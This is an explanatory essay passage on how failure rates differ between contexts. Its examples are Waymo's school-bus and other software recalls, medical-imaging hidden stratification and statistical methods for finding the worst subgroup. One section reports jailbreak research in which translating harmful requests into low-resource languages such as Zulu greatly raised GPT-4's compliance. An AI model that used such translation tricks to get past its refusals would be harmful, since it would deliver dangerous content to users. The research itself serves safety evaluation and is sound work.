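The gaps in Waymo's scenario list would matter little if its cars handled the missing situations about as well as the listed ones, but a great deal if a few of the missing situations caused most of the failures. Much of the disagreement about operating records is a factual one about how much failure rates differ between contexts. People who trust a large total expect modest differences, while sceptics expect a few contexts to be far worse than the rest.

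Suppose the failure rate in the worst context is at most c times the average. A record of E units with no failures bounds the average at 3/E, so the rate in any context is at most 3c/E. In the example with 30 million failure-free conversations, the average is at most 0.1 failures per million, and an assessor who can justify c = 3 can claim at most 0.3 per million in every context. The rarest context's own 4,010 conversations gave a bound of 750 per million, which is tighter than the bound based on the average only if c is above 7,500.

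If c is small, pooling is fairly safe, and a change in the usage mix can multiply the failure rate by at most c. If c is large, the contexts aren't really exchangeable, so pooling pulls the estimate for the worst context towards a misleading average. An old record is then also weak evidence about a new setting. In both cases, a claim about the average failure rate holds as long as the usage mix stays the same.

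A context's share of use also limits its failure rate. A context with a share s of all use adds s times its own failure rate to the average, so its rate can't exceed 1/s times the average. A context with half of all use can have at most twice the average rate, but one with 0.1% could have 1,000 times the average, so the real dispute is about small contexts. The limit applies even to groups nobody has thought of. After 30 million clean conversations, any group with 1% of use has a failure rate of at most 10 per million.

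### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, with some exceptions on wider roads. Waymo's cars did this, but they also had features to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after the update, some cars waiting for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

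Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. By 17 November they had updated every affected car. Waymo knew of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December.

NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October because of a media report about one car in Atlanta. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, because the system had passed 100 million miles and was adding about 2 million a week.

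The violations continued after the update. In December, Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the Austin school district's buses, and the district recorded two or three more violations afterwards, according to an article filed with the Oregon Legislature. School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

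One of the January cases had a different cause, so fixing the August fault would not have prevented it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

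On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall worked, because "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 2,895 vehicles covered.

That majority proves the problem continued, but it doesn't show that the update achieved nothing. Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the update, and about 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. If the rate per mile had stayed the same, at least 85% of the incidents would have come after the update. If just over half did, the rate fell by about 80%. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

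Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) could not verify this. At its autumn 2025 rate, Waymo would have had more than 30 in the school weeks since March. Something has probably improved, though a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it, someone reports it and the police issue a ticket.

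### Why the average missed it

This failure could not have shown up in the fleet's crash rate, because none of the recalled behaviour led to a crash. At 170 million miles, with data to the end of 2025, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the figure was still 82% at 271 million miles.

Even if some of the violations had hurt people, Waymo's total number of injury crashes, 183 by June 2026, would hardly have changed. Someone watching only that total would need about 35 extra injury crashes to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If one illegal pass in 100 injured somebody, it would take about 3,500 illegal passes to produce those 35 crashes. Waymo's engineers found the problem within weeks because they were tracking events at school buses separately.

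Waymo answered questions about the buses with an average. Its statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* cited 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than the human benchmark. Koopman quotes the same reply in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* and objects that Waymo had twice promised the problem was fixed. The figure is relevant to pedestrian safety overall, but it is very weak evidence about the safety of children getting off a bus, because they must be a tiny share of the pedestrians the cars meet.

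Waymo has also claimed to be safer than human drivers around school buses, which is the right kind of claim because it concerns a particular context. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a survey-based estimate that US drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, which is about 13 times per million miles if they drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles. Jang's mileage estimate for Austin implies that Waymo drove about 3.3 million miles there from August to mid-January, so its 24 violations come to about 7 per million miles. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo. The claim may well be true, but the two counts come from different methods, and neither is a rate per bus encountered.

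Human violations are also spread over many drivers. A district police officer told the Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend once ticketed, whereas the Waymos "were not learning". Cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake wherever the same situation arises, and ticketing one car doesn't change the others.

Los Angeles schools told Blad that they had no documented violations, although Waymo drives far more there than in Austin. This apparently large difference between the cities may reflect how violations are recorded. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and a district without them would document fewer violations even if the cars behaved identically.

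### Gates, floods and construction zones

Waymo has recalled its software over several other narrow situations: gate collisions (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025), floods (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

| Situation | Vehicles recalled | Known events | After the first remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
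| Gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions in two years, no injuries | Waymo reports a much lower likelihood |
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Violations continued |
| Flooded higher-speed roads | 3,791 | One car drove into flood water | Another car did so a month later |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 cars drove in, on three days | Seven of the 13 came after it |

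The flood case shows how hard it can be to define a context. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water on a 40 mph road, slowed down but kept going, and ended up in a creek. Waymo then kept its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. In May a Waymo car in Atlanta drove onto a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any alert, according to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo's controls relied partly on those alerts, according to The Next Web, so they defined the dangerous context by flood warnings and missed a road that had flooded before any warning was issued.

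The construction-zone failures also came in clusters. Five cars made the mistake in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. That leaves one other failure, so the 13 events are closer to three independent ones.

These recalls are good evidence that some contexts are much worse than others, but they can't show how many contexts are. They list only situations where somebody found a failure, and don't include how often cars handled a gate or a closed lane correctly.

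### Where the rates are similar

Broader divisions of Waymo's record show much smaller differences. In Los Angeles, its weakest city, the injury rate is 35% of the human benchmark, compared with 18% overall, so c is only about 2 relative to human drivers. IIHS found a wider range between cities, but one of its four results rested on two crashes. Reductions are also similar for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In its September update, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes with motorcyclists, a somewhat smaller reduction than for the other two groups. That figure comes from about 8 crashes where human drivers would have had 44, which gives an interval of roughly 64% to 92%.

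The spread is larger across the narrower crash types used in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo's injury crash rate relative to human drivers is about 14 times higher for front-to-rear crashes than for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Crash types aren't contexts, but the pattern suggests that both sides can be right, with small differences between cities and large ones between specific situations.

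The kind of failure probably matters too. Noticing a pedestrian and braking is a skill a car uses everywhere, and Waymo pointed out that this part of the system kept working while its cars passed the buses. Waiting for a stop arm depends on a rule that applies in only one situation, so a fault in that rule has no effect anywhere else. Injury rates may therefore vary less between contexts than rates of breaking particular rules.

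### Language models

Tests of language models have found very large differences in failure rates between contexts. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and the answers back into English. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Developers have replaced that model several times since, so the figures show how large a gap can be but don't measure the gap in current models. The rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, which is more recent, found an even bigger gap between two phrasings of one request.

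The length of a conversation can also matter. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. This experiment measured the quality of the work, not its safety, but OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI based this on real use but gave no failure rate.

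The failure rate in deployment also depends on how often people make harmful requests, so none of the test results measures it. The gap between Zulu and English in deployment would match the gap in the test only if people made harmful requests equally often in both languages.

The best measurements of real use suggest smaller differences between contexts, but they don't divide the data in the right way to test this. Williams and colleagues' forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most if the prompts had come from a different source. But their two ChatGPT deployments had a similar mix of uses, and a far higher failure rate in a rare language could go unnoticed in their totals.

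### Medical imaging

In a well-known example from medical AI, a good overall score hid a poor result. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Overall, the model gave a patient with the condition a higher score than one without it 87% of the time. This figure rose to 94% for patients who already had a chest drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, and fell to 77% for those who didn't. Patients without a drain are the ones a doctor most needs the model to find.

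A later study, *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-Served Patient Populations* (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021), found that other chest X-ray models wrongly classed X-rays as healthy more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, and younger people. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that differences between groups in how common disease was, and labelling errors in the datasets, could produce much of the same pattern. The 2021 study supports the general warning about overall scores, but it is less clear how much of each gap comes from the model itself. Both studies used stored images, so neither measured how often the models misled doctors in hospitals.

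### Contexts chosen after the failures

Some contexts are easy to list in advance. Traffic law already treats school buses as a special case, and Waymo had written software for them. Others become obvious only after something goes wrong, as the chest drains did. Choosing a context because it contains failures can mislead, since some contexts will contain several by chance.

Suppose reviewers check a million conversations, divided equally among 1,000 contexts, and every context has the same true rate of 5 mild errors in 10,000. Each context will have an average of 0.5 errors in its 1,000 conversations. But there is an 83% chance that at least one context will have four or more, which makes it look at least eight times worse than average. If the reviewers checked another 1,000 conversations from that context, they would have a 61% chance of finding no errors.

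Reviewers can use new data to tell a real problem from bad luck. A context that really is eight times worse than average has a 76% chance of showing at least three errors in the first check, but about 14 ordinary contexts would also show at least three by chance. The reviewers could then take about 1,700 new conversations from each of those 15 contexts. This would give them an 80% chance of confirming the bad one, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly flagging any of the others. The second check needs only 25,500 conversations because it is limited to the contexts picked out by the first.

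In the school-bus case, Waymo and NHTSA had both identified the context by October 2025. The violations that followed were fresh data, because they couldn't have influenced the choice of context.

### Searching for the worst group

Analysts can also search for a bad context without listing the candidates one by one. They choose a minimum size, say 1% of use, and look for the group of at least that size with the highest failure rate. Without a minimum, the worst group would always be a single conversation that failed. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021) study this problem in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations*. If μ(z) is the failure rate for cases with recorded features z, the worst group of share s consists of the cases with the highest values of μ(z), up to a share s of all use. A simple version of the search has four steps:

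1. Split the checked conversations at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a model that predicts failures from recorded features such as language, topic and length.
3. Apply it to the second half and pick out the 1% with the highest predicted risk.
4. Measure how often those conversations actually failed.

The second half provides the fresh data, so the measured rate is a fair estimate for the group that the search found. The prediction model may have missed a worse group, so the result is a lower limit on the worst group's rate.

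The smaller the group, the more data it takes to measure its failure rate. Measuring a rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures. If the worst 1% of use fails 40 times in 10,000, the second half of the data would need 2.4 million conversations to contain that many failures. If the developer can recognise the group beforehand and sample only from it, 24,000 conversations are enough. Halving the minimum group size doubles the 2.4 million but leaves the 24,000 unchanged.

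A search can find only groups that the recorded features describe. If a car's log doesn't record the presence of a school bus, or a hospital's data don't include chest drains, the prediction model can pick out those cases only through another recorded feature that correlates with them.

### What would settle the question for one system

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025) asked Waymo for most of the data needed to judge how its cars behave around school buses. It asked how many times each car had met a stopped bus, which software version was running and exactly where the car was in each incident, whether remote staff were involved, and whether the system's approach to buses varied from place to place. The rule of three applies directly if encounters are the unit. Waymo said in an earlier statement, reported by Blad, that its cars handle thousands of encounters a week.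 At 5,000 a week, showing that the violation rate is at most one in 100,000 encounters would require 60 school weeks without a violation, during which the software must not get worse at this task. Comparing the cars with human drivers would also require a human violation rate per encounter, collected with the same cameras.

To find out more generally whether failures gather in a few contexts, a developer needs the same counts for many contexts, and enough failures to compare them. If 100 contexts are used equally and their failure rates are typically 50% above or below the average, it takes roughly 150 to 200 failures in total to show that the rates differ at all. A developer with no serious failures on record can count milder ones instead. That helps only if mild and serious failures are concentrated in the same contexts, which the developer would have to check separately.
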